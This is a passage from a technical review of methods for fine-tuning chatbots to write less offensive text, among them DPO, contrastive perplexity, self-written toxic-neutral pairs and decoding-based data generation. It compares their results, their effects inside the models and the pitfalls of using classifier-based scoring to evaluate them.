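5. **Train the real chatbot.** Replace the ideal chatbot π* with the chatbot in training, π, and take the negative logarithm of the probability in step 4.

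The result is the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Step 4 works only if both replies have the same prompt, because otherwise Z(x) would not cancel. ParaDetox sentences have no prompt, so developers who want to use them for DPO have to give both sentences in a pair the same empty or invented prompt. The two replies in each of Zhang and colleagues' pairs already share a prompt.

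Each expression inside the square brackets measures how much a reply's log-probability has changed since training began. At the start both are zero, so their difference is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, the neutral reply's log-probability rises by 1 and the toxic reply's falls by 6. The difference is then 7, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is 0.668, the loss falls to 0.403.

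The strength of each adjustment depends on the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that training pushes the neutral reply's probability up and the toxic reply's down with equal weight, β × σ(−margin). This weight shrinks as the chatbot gets better at separating the two replies, from 0.050 to 0.033 in the example, so training concentrates on the pairs that the chatbot doesn't yet separate well.

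### DPO can work while both replies become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. The table compares the example above with one in which the neutral reply also becomes less likely.

| Outcome with β = 0.1 | Change in neutral log-probability | Change in toxic log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
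| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Neutral rises, toxic falls | +1 | −6 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Both fall | −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

In the last row, the chatbot has become 20 times less likely to give the neutral reply, but the loss is as low as when that reply became more likely.

This happens often. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push both probabilities towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fell on held-out test data.

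When both replies in a pair become less likely, other replies must become more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. This is harmless if those other replies mean much the same as the neutral one, but Razin and colleagues showed that they can mean the opposite. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more likely.

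Their explanation rests on how a model scores words. It represents each possible next token as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token minus the rejected one. Suppose the first number stands for negation and the second for informality, with "No" at (1, 0.5), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0.5). To find how much each token's score changes, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. "Never" loses 2 and "No" loses 0.75, while "Yes" gains 1.25. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has benefited most. (Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these values are invented.)

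Training on longer replies can fail in the same way. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some of the probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

The theory predicts that the preferred reply loses more when the two replies look similar to the model. To measure this, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states at each token of a reply, giving a list of numbers h⁺ for the preferred reply and h⁻ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is:

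CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A higher score means the two replies are more similar. If h⁺ is (2, 1), a rejected reply with h⁻ = (2, 0) scores −1, and a less similar one with h⁻ = (−1, 1) scores −6. Removing the highest-scoring pairs before training prevented the collapse in refusals.

Developers often make the two sentences in a toxic-neutral pair as similar as they can, as with Klein and Nabi's hard negatives. If the result about similarity also holds for these pairs, they are among the most likely to make the neutral reply less probable.

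Several studies blame similar replies when fine-tuning lowers the probability of the preferred reply, but they measure similarity in different ways, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), so their findings may not fully apply to toxic and neutral pairs. Razin and colleagues found that the CHES score identified the pairs that caused the problem in general preference data, while measures based on shared tokens did not. Two sentences that differ by one swear word look almost identical to a reader, but their representations in the model may be less similar. Even if the neutral sentence loses probability, the chatbot may choose another polite reply. The toxic ratio is a better check than the loss because it measures what the chatbot writes.

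Developers can also combine DPO with imitation:

loss = DPO loss − λ ln π(y⁺|x)

The extra term rewards the chatbot for making the neutral reply likely, not just more likely than the toxic one. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.4 higher for the outcome in which both probabilities fall than for the one in which the neutral reply's probability rises. In the refusal experiment, however, Razin and colleagues found that adding this term was less effective than removing the most similar pairs.

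### Contrastive perplexity

Instead of single pairs, Klein and Nabi compare all the neutral and toxic paraphrases of a sentence at once. They calculate the model's perplexity φ for each paraphrase, then take the average for the neutral group, c. Each sentence gets a closeness value, which is highest when its perplexity equals that average:

closeness(x) = exp(−|φ(x) − c| / τ)

The temperature τ determines how quickly closeness falls with distance. The group's score is the neutral sentences' share of the total closeness:

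score = Σ closeness(neutral) / [Σ closeness(neutral) + w × Σ closeness(toxic)]

The loss is −ln(score). Training moves the perplexity of the neutral paraphrases towards their average and that of the toxic sentences away from it. The weight w makes the toxic sentences count for more, so training has to move their perplexity further.

Suppose two neutral paraphrases have perplexities of 8 and 10, so their average is 9, and one toxic paraphrase has a perplexity of 10. With τ and w both set to 1, all three are equally close to the average, and the score is 0.67. If training raises the toxic paraphrase's perplexity to 14, the score rises to 0.99 and the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.01.

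Klein and Nabi's printed formulas don't quite match this description. The 2024 version of the paper lacks the minus sign in the closeness formula. With the formula as printed, the score in the example would fall from 0.67 to 0.04 as the toxic sentence moved away, so training would pull insults towards the neutral paraphrases. In the 2025 version, the temperature cancels out of the ratio and has no effect. Since their trained models did become less toxic, the code probably follows the description, but anyone reproducing the method should check.

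Like DPO, contrastive perplexity controls only the relative positions of toxic and neutral sentences. If the neutral average is 9, a toxic sentence with a perplexity of 4 would score 0.99, the same as one with a perplexity of 14, even though the insult would have become easier for the model to write. In practice, perplexity on toxic sentences rose, as intended. For Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, it rose from 5.04 to 7.94 on toxic validation sentences but only from 3.03 to 3.59 on neutral ones. The toxic sentences started with a higher perplexity than the neutral ones, so pushing them away from the neutral average raised it further.

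Klein and Nabi fine-tuned the chatbot in one pass over the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### What happens when one half is missing

Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral 7B on each half separately. They then gave it toxic statements about minorities to continue and measured the toxic ratio with HateBERT, a hate speech classifier. A second model scored how similar in meaning each continuation was to its prompt, with 1 for identical meaning.

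| Training text | Similarity to prompt | Toxic ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 33.1% |
| Neutral only | 0.77 | 65.1% |
| Toxic only | 0.08 | 0.0% |
| Both, one sentence of each | 0.50 | 17.2% |
| Both, seven sentences of each | 0.33 | 4.3% |
| Both, in the mix chosen for the final model | 0.40 | 4.3% |

Training the model to imitate only the neutral text nearly doubled the toxic ratio. Judging by the similarity score, this may be because the model had become more likely to repeat its prompts, which were offensive. It may have learned from the groups of paraphrases that restating a sentence is a good way to continue, though Klein and Nabi didn't test this.

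Imitation doesn't always make a chatbot more offensive. Xu and colleagues' chatbot also imitated only neutral replies, and it became much politer. Its training examples included the abusive messages, whereas Klein and Nabi's neutral sentences came without any abuse to respond to. Imitation probably needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, or at least the abusive prompts, to teach a chatbot how to respond to abuse.

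When the researchers trained the model only to make toxic text less likely, it stopped writing language and produced strings of a single character. Its toxic ratio was 0.0% because no classifier would flag such strings as toxic. The training didn't reward any alternative to toxic text, so it could easily make toxic English less likely by making all English less likely. DPO protects against this in two ways. Its updates shrink as the gap between the probabilities of the neutral and toxic replies grows, and making the neutral reply less likely along with the toxic one doesn't widen that gap.

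Using one toxic and one neutral sentence may have worked less well partly because a single neutral sentence is its own average, so training can only change its distance from the toxic one. Results with one of each also varied more, by 6.8 percentage points either way, compared with 1.0 for the final mix. Using seven of each reduced toxicity as much as the final mix, but the continuations were less closely related to their prompts.

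### What DPO changes inside a model

DPO changes a model's parameters very little. Lee and colleagues gave the first detailed account of this in 2024, using the medium-sized version of GPT-2.

In models like GPT-2, each layer has thousands of neurons that add to a running internal state. Each neuron has a key, which determines how strongly it responds to the current state, and a value, which it adds to the state in proportion to that response. With key kᵢ, value vᵢ and current state x, the layer's neurons together add:

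Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = activation function(x · kᵢ)

Some values make particular words more likely. To find those linked to toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal states, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 values that pointed closest to the classifier's toxic direction. One made swear words more likely, and another did the same for words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". When they subtracted only the swear-word value from the final state as the model wrote, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text.

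DPO lowered the score to 0.208. GPT-2 now continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an obscenity. Yet every set of parameters, including the values that promoted obscenities, was practically unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly.

At any moment most neurons are inactive, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative response rather than zero. Changing such a neuron's value in one direction therefore shifts the model's internal state slightly in the opposite direction. Small changes across many neurons were enough to make the model avoid the insults while leaving its ordinary writing mostly intact. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the changes small and spread out.

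To confirm that the toxic neurons still worked, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten, which made them respond more strongly. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. They concluded that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write insults rather than removing it.

That part of the account has held up better than the idea that a few toxic neurons explain most of the reduction. Amplifying seven neurons can make a model toxic again even if suppressing them was only a small part of what DPO did. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few neurons explain most of the reduction in four models, using the same 24,576 pairs for DPO. In each model before DPO, they set the responses of selected neurons to their average levels after DPO. If those neurons were responsible, the toxicity score should have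 fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The original explanation was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, and it explains very little of the reduction in Llama and Gemma. The GPT-2 scores differ from Lee and colleagues' because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier.

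Yang and colleagues found that the change was spread across nearly all the neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is proportional to its response times how far its value points in the toxic direction. DPO lowered the responses of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. The researchers split the neurons into four groups, by whether they point towards or away from toxicity and whether their responses were positive or negative before training. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and respond positively.

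Yang and colleagues say that changing all four groups of neurons together matches or outperforms DPO at reducing toxicity. This is true of GPT-2 and Mistral, but in Llama and Gemma the change achieves about 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction. A somewhat larger reduction than DPO's was likely, because the groups contain only the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO, just over half of the total. The other neurons moved towards toxicity and cancelled part of DPO's gain. Changing the four groups also made the models slightly worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

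The researchers also adjusted neurons directly according to which way they point, without training or sentence pairs. With suitable settings, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. That supports the idea of many small shifts, though the adjusted models again did worse than the DPO versions on the Wikipedia test.

Contrastive perplexity also seems to change how a model represents toxic text, but the evidence for this is weaker. Klein and Nabi plotted Mistral 7B's internal representations of toxic and neutral sentences in two dimensions. The two kinds were mixed together before training and formed separate clusters afterwards. They conclude that the model learned a more structured representation. But Yang and colleagues' simple classifier distinguished toxic from harmless comments with over 91% accuracy using the internal states of a Mistral 7B that had not been detoxified.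 The training may only have made an existing distinction prominent enough to show in a two-dimensional plot.

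## How much less offensive do the trained models become?

Chatbots fine-tuned on toxic-neutral pairs give offensive replies much less often, but they still give some. In the most direct comparison, one chatbot gave toxic replies to 39.5% of a set of mostly hateful prompts before training, 27.8% after training on human-written pairs, and 20.0% after training on pairs it had written itself. Other experiments report larger reductions, though at least one came from a model whose replies were no longer relevant to the prompt. All of these experiments used an automatic classifier to identify toxic replies.

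The models are small by current standards. One has 13 billion parameters, and the rest have 8 billion or fewer. All date from 2024 or earlier.

### Human-written, ChatGPT-written and self-written pairs

Zhang and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune four instruction-following chatbots on three kinds of pairs. The first kind was written by humans and came from ParaDetox. The second came from DetoxLLM, for which ChatGPT wrote one half of each pair. For the third, each chatbot continued 20,000 ToxiGen statements and corrected its own toxic continuations. The researchers then gave each chatbot 4,000 other ToxiGen statements and measured its toxic ratio with Perspective API.

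| Chatbot | Before training | Human-written pairs | ChatGPT-written pairs | Self-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The self-written pairs worked best for all four chatbots, cutting the toxic ratio by 44% to 76%, compared with 9% to 52% for the human-written pairs.

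ChatGPT's pairs did slightly better than the human-written ones for three of the four chatbots, although there were only about half as many of them (7,453 against 15,000). The differences are only 1 to 3 percentage points, which is about how much Klein and Nabi's results varied when they repeated their own training with different random seeds. The subject matter of ChatGPT's pairs may also have helped, because DetoxLLM's sources include hate forums, which are closer to ToxiGen's statements about minorities than the everyday swearing in ParaDetox is. It is safest to conclude that the two kinds of pairs worked about equally well for this purpose.

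### Why the self-written pairs had a head start

Only the self-written pairs came from ToxiGen, which also supplied the test prompts. The chatbots trained on those pairs were therefore tested on the same kind of statement about the same 13 groups as in their training data, while the others were tested on unfamiliar material.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 ParaDetox sentences as prompts for Llama 3.2 3B. Training the model on its own ToxiGen pairs lowered its toxic ratio from 9.16% to 7.30%, a cut of 20%, compared with 76% on ToxiGen prompts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have been specific to ToxiGen, although the paper describes the result as strong generalisation.

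In the same experiment, self-written pairs had no clear advantage over human-written ones when both came from the same source as the test. Llama 3.2 3B reached 6.38% after training on pairs it had made from ParaDetox sentences. It reached 6.63% with COUNT, a method that trains on ParaDetox's human-written pairs by making the neutral sentence more likely and the toxic one less likely. That is a difference of about ten replies in 4,000. The training methods also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the pairs, but it makes the large gaps in the table weaker evidence that chatbots write better pairs than people.

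The training settings for Llama 3.1 8B favoured the self-written pairs. The researchers went through those pairs twice, but through ParaDetox only once and with a tenth of the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model's parameters. Part of the gap between 27.8% and 20.0% may come from this gentler training on the human-written data. The comparison for Llama 3 8B is fairer, because the researchers went through each dataset once, at similar learning rates, and used fewer self-written pairs than human-written ones (9,230 against 15,000). The self-written pairs still did better (21.5% against 30.1%), so harder training can't fully explain their advantage.

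### Fewer toxic replies, but the worst are almost as bad

Training reduced the number of toxic replies much more than it softened the worst ones. After training on its own pairs, Llama 3.1 8B still gave toxic replies to about 800 of the 4,000 ToxiGen prompts. Its highest toxicity score fell only from 96.8% to 90.6%, and the average of its fifty highest scores fell from 90.0% to 78.5%. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest drop in that average, from 86.4% to 66.6%. Training on DetoxLLM's pairs raised Llama 3 8B's highest score from 95.6% to 97.4%, although the highest score among 4,000 replies depends partly on chance.

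Perspective API's scores are only a rough guide to how vicious a text is, but the chatbots could still write unmistakable insults. Leftover toxicity in the training data probably didn't cause this, because Perspective API flagged at most 0.02% of the neutral sentences that the chatbots had written. The result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write insults without removing it.

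### Cleaning the prompt before answering

Chatbots tend to mirror the tone of a prompt, so another approach is to clean the prompt first. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that masking the toxic phrases in a prompt made the continuations much less toxic. But the models of the time were poor at finding those phrases themselves. GPT2-XL found 4%, Llama 2 7B 12.5% and Mistral 7B Instruct 13%. The researchers therefore used other tools to prepare training examples in three steps.

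1. A small neural network scores short stretches of the prompt and marks the toxic ones.
2. Another model replaces the marked stretches with inoffensive wording.
3. The model in training writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt. Perspective API scores them, and the least toxic one becomes the example to imitate.

The model then learns to write all the steps itself. An extra loss moves the internal representation of its output towards the chosen continuation and away from the toxic ones. After training, the same model rewrites the prompt and then continues its own less toxic version.

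Tang and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, measuring the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 79.0% to 6.0% on toxic prompts and from 24.3% to 4.1% on harmless ones. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 84.5% to 7.5% and from 24.7% to 4.6%. These results give no sign that the method stops working as models grow, but the 13-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these experiments and is not much larger than the 7-billion one.

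The researchers also had ChatGPT write the training data for each step, and this data worked almost as well as CMD's. They took the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts. For Llama 2 7B, the average was 0.17 with CMD's data and 0.19 with ChatGPT's. Perspective API had selected the continuations for CMD's data and also scored the results, which may explain a lead this small.

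Zhang and colleagues later compared CMD's data with self-written pairs, using the same 6,000 prompts to produce both. On another test set, Llama 3.2 3B's toxic ratio fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD's data and to 11.4% with its own pairs. CMD's data did slightly better on the single worst reply (90.2% against 91.1%). With the same prompts, the self-written pairs led by only 3 percentage points. For the same chatbot, they had led the human-written pairs by 8 points and the ChatGPT-written pairs by 9, but those pairs came from other sources.

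### Contrastive perplexity on three base models

Klein and Nabi obtained some of the lowest toxic ratios with contrastive perplexity. They tested it on three 7-billion-parameter base models from 2023. Each model continued toxic statements from SafeNLP. The neutral statements in the training data also came from SafeNLP, so the training again matched the test. Klein and Nabi again used HateBERT to measure the toxic ratio, and the table also shows how similar in meaning the continuations were to their prompts.

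| Model | Toxic ratio before | Toxic ratio after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 58.9% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Llama 2's drop was by far the largest of the three but is the least convincing. Before training, the model often repeated its prompt, and repeating a hateful statement counts as toxic. Training stopped the repetition but lowered the similarity score too far, to 0.24. Klein and Nabi associate a score of 0.3 or less with degeneration, meaning text that is trivial or unrelated to the prompt.

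Mistral's result is more persuasive because its continuations stayed almost as close to the prompts as before. Toxicity also fell in its instruction-following version, from 26.9% to 2.8%. Falcon's continuations also stayed on the subject, but more than a third were still toxic.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial chatbot of the time, scored 3.4% on the same test without any of this training, and its similarity was 0.53. It was about as inoffensive as the best of the specially trained small models, and its replies stayed closer to the prompt. Klein and Nabi attribute its low score to extensive red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model so that its developers can correct it.

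### Against DPO and other preference methods

Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral 7B with three established methods. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and here a hate speech classifier supplied the reward. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores each reply by the average log-probability of its tokens. The table gives the training times relative to contrastive perplexity.

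| Method | Toxic ratio | Similarity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% ± 0.5 | 0.48 | none |
| SimPO | 28.3% ± 2.9 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9% ± 3.7 | 0.35 | 4 |
| DPO | 7.4% ± 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% ± 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 |

Contrastive perplexity was the fastest method and had the lowest toxic ratio. It clearly beat SimPO and PPO, but its 3-point lead over DPO could partly be chance, because DPO's results typically vary that much between runs. The ranking also depends on how well each method was set up, and Klein and Nabi searched systematically for good settings for contrastive perplexity, their own method. DPO's similarity of 0.32 is only just above the level they associate with degeneration.

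The researchers also used the trained Mistral 7B Instruct to rewrite text from other models. When Mistral 7B wrote the text, an untrained copy of the rewriter left 24.1% of it toxic and the trained copy left 9.9%. Training Mistral 7B directly had worked better (4.3%), but Falcon's toxic ratio was lower with the trained rewriter (16.6%) than after direct training (36.6%). If a chatbot responds poorly to training, a developer may reduce its toxicity more by adding a rewriter, but would then have to run two models.

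### Training on neutral text alone

Two methods reduced toxicity by training only on synthetic neutral text, whereas imitating neutral paraphrases nearly doubled Mistral 7B's toxic ratio in Klein and Nabi's experiments. In the two methods that reduced toxicity, a model trained on hate speech helped determine what the neutral text would be.

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, first trained a copy of GPT2-XL on 25,150 hateful statements from the dataset introduced in *Learning from the Worst*. They then generated new text by choosing tokens that the original model found likely and the toxic copy found unlikely:

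score(token) = ln p(token | original model) − ln p(token | toxic copy)

If the original model gives "people" a probability of 0.20 and the toxic copy gives it 0.05, the word's score is ln 4, or 1.39. An insult with a probability of 0.02 in the original and 0.10 in the copy scores −1.61. To keep the text readable, the program considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the original model's top choice.

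The calculation has a second interpretation. For a whole text x, if θ stands for a model's parameters, the score is approximately:

score(x) ≈ −(θ_toxic − θ_original) · ∇ ln p(x | original model)

The expression in brackets is the change that training on hate speech made to the parameters. The last part is the direction in which training on x would move them. A text therefore scores well if training on it would move the parameters in the opposite direction to training on hate speech. Strictly, this applies only to GPT2-XL, because other models have different parameters. Experiments are needed to tell whether the text also works for them.

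The result was 640 texts on ordinary subjects, such as climate models and a motorcycle tour. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL and three larger models on these texts. They measured the share of ToxiGen prompts for which Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. With the better of two learning rates, this share fell from 78% to 28% for OPT 6.7B, an early Meta model, from 60% to 33% for Falcon 7B, and from 58% to 29% for Llama 2 7B.

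It isn't clear how much UniDetox's special choice of tokens contributed. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary GPT2-XL text at the lower learning rate. Falcon's share fell to 46% with the ordinary text and to 42% with UniDetox's. Llama 2's hardly changed with either (57% and 55%). The impressive results came from a learning rate five times higher, which had no such control. At that rate the models went through the 640 texts almost forty times and learned other habits from them besides politeness. For example, GPT2-XL and OPT both continued a remark about bisexuality with the same words about a new study "released Wednesday". A model that learns to write like a newspaper will insult people less often for that reason alone.

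At the lower rate, the training raised the share of offensive replies from the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 39% to 44%. Meta had already trained that version to be safe, and fine-tuning on text from an older model may have weakened the effect of Meta's training.

### Rewriting hate speech before training on it

The system in *Detoxification for LLM* instead makes neutral text by rewriting hateful statements. Qwen2.5 3B does the rewriting, while a smaller Qwen model trained on hate speech predicts the same tokens. Where the two disagree, a program lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model most favours. The strength of this intervention depends on δ, a measure of the distance between the two models' predictions:

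α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the predictions agree, δ and α are both zero and nothing changes. If δ is 1, α is 0.41, and the program subtracts 41% of the size of the toxic model's score from each selected token's score. The system makes 18 attempts at each statement and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

The paper proposes this as a way to clean whole pre-training corpora, but the researchers tested it on a much smaller scale, by fine-tuning existing models on 640 rewritten statements. They compared these models with ones trained on UniDetox's texts. The figures again give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

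| Model | Before training | UniDetox | Rewritten hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 28% | 16% |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% | 26% | 16% |
| Falcon 7B | 59% | 31% | 13% |

(The abstract reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is UniDetox's result. The untrained model scored 0.54.)

These figures cover statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the same subjects as the training data. The test also included statements about disabled people, whom the training data didn't cover. For those prompts, models trained on the rewritten statements produced a toxic continuation 15% to 19% of the time, compared with 18% to 28% for models trained with UniDetox. The effect therefore extended beyond the groups in the training data, though the statements all came from ToxiGen.

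Much of the system may be unnecessary for larger models. When Qwen rewrote the statements from a prompt alone, without the toxic model, the share fell to 25% for Llama 2, 19% for OPT and 18% for Falcon, which is 79% to 95% of the full system's improvement. Only GPT2-XL needed more than prompting, which lowered its share from 54% to 48%. Although less toxic, the models trained on rewritten hate speech wrote less fluent and less varied text than those trained with UniDetox.

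### When a classifier both chooses the data and grades the results

All these figures come from classifiers. Two of the five projects used the same classifier to help select the training text and to score the trained models.

| Training data | What selected the texts | What graded the models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written pairs | The chatbot itself | Perspective API |
| CMD | Perspective API | Perspective API |
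| Contrastive perplexity | No classifier | HateBERT |
| UniDetox | A model trained on hate speech | Detoxify |
| Rewritten hate speech | Detoxify and a similarity score | Detoxify |

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call this circular evaluation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, and they found it in some of the field's most influential resources. If a classifier misses polite prejudice, such text gets into the training data. A model trained on the data may then learn polite prejudice and can still score well, because the same classifier will miss it again in the test.

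In one of the rewritten statements in *Detoxification for LLM*, the narrator still feels uneasy whenever a black man enters the bookshop. The text passed as detoxified because the insults were gone, although it is still racist. A model that learned from many such examples could express prejudice more politely and still get a better score.

The self-written pairs and contrastive perplexity avoid this problem, so their results are more trustworthy in that respect. But an independent classifier can also be wrong. Perspective API scores each text by itself, so it may pass a mild reply that agrees with a racist prompt. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses veiled hate, such as that in ToxiGen, and that it processes only the first 501 characters of a text. It would therefore miss an insult late in a long reply.

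### How much does the choice of classifier matter?

Lu and colleagues scored the same models with both Detoxify and Perspective API. Before UniDetox, Llama 2 7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 58% of prompts according to Detoxify and 42% according to Perspective API. After UniDetox, the figures were 29% and 14%. The improvement is large with either classifier, but the remaining rate of offensive output is about twice as high when measured with Detoxify.

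Detoxify and Perspective API scores agree less well on the rival methods. LM-Steer reduces toxicity by adjusting a model's representations of words, while DExperts compares the model's predictions with those of a toxic copy as the model writes. On Detoxify, LM-Steer reduced Llama 2's score from 58% to 47%, slightly worse than DExperts at 45%. On Perspective API, LM-Steer reduced it from 42% to 19%, much better than DExperts at 26%. A developer choosing between the two methods would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the classifier. Small differences between methods therefore mean little until a second classifier or, better still, a group of people has confirmed them.

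Updates to a single classifier can also change the results. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective API. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Updated scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

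### Perspective API is about to close

Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements for self-written pairs or CMD with the original classifier.

Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare a replacement with the original. These scores don't cover replies from newly trained chatbots. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers with fixed versions. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity.

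## What does the training do to the quality of replies?

Training on toxic-neutral pairs does little harm to a chatbot's fluency or its scores on knowledge tests, at least in the small models that researchers have tried. But the replies tend to be less relevant to the user's message, and some chatbots become more repetitive. The biggest risk is that a chatbot learns to avoid difficult subjects. This risk depends a good deal on the neutral sentences, because a chatbot trained on brush-offs and refusals will learn to give them.

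A chatbot can keep one kind of quality while losing another. Its replies may be fluent but useless, or it may do well in exams but refuse to discuss religion. None of the experiments below measured all of fluency, knowledge, relevance, variety and willingness to answer in the same chatbot.

### Fluency

Klein and Nabi measured how well Mistral 7B predicted Wikipedia articles before and after training with contrastive perplexity. Its perplexity rose only from 7.20 to 7.27. As mentioned earlier, it rose more on neutral sentences about minorities, which suggests that the model lost the most fluency on the subjects it had trained on.

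Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the chatbots' own replies, and their results are less tidy.

| Chatbot | Before training | Human-written pairs | ChatGPT-written pairs | Self-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.85 | 4.57 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.43 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.11 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 4.82 |

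Training on self-written pairs more than doubled perplexity for two of the four chatbots. The researchers conclude that quality stayed high, based on an average perplexity below 5 after training, but no particular value separates good text from bad.

The rise in perplexity isn't necessarily bad either, because a perplexity as low as 1.85 can be a sign of repetition. In one sample, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B calls Native Americans savages three times in a few lines. The model's perplexity rose by about the same amount whichever pairs the researchers used, and even 1,383 self-written pairs raised it to 4.43. A little training of any kind may have been enough to make the model less repetitive.

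Perplexity is a poor measure of a reply's quality because predictable text scores better, and informative text is often hard to predict. Suppose a chatbot replies "I don't know" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The perplexity is 1.2. If it instead names a particular law or date, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four tokens, the perplexity is 4.0. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the evasive reply scores much better. Xu and colleagues also warn that perplexity alone doesn't measure the quality of generated text well, and they also had people compare conversations.

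### Knowledge and reasoning

Mistral 7B lost little knowledge or reasoning ability. Its score changed by no more than one percentage point on eight of the ten standard tests that Klein and Nabi ran. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 71% to 68%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score went from 35% to 34%. Such losses, which researchers call an alignment tax, are usually larger in small models than in large ones.

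The instruction-following version of Mistral scored only 51% on TriviaQA after the same training. The paper describes this version's losses as minor, but the table has no scores for it before that training. Readers can't tell whether contrastive perplexity lowered the score or it was already low.

Zhang and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Chatbot | Before training | Human-written pairs | Self-written pairs |
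|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 36.7% | 39.6% |
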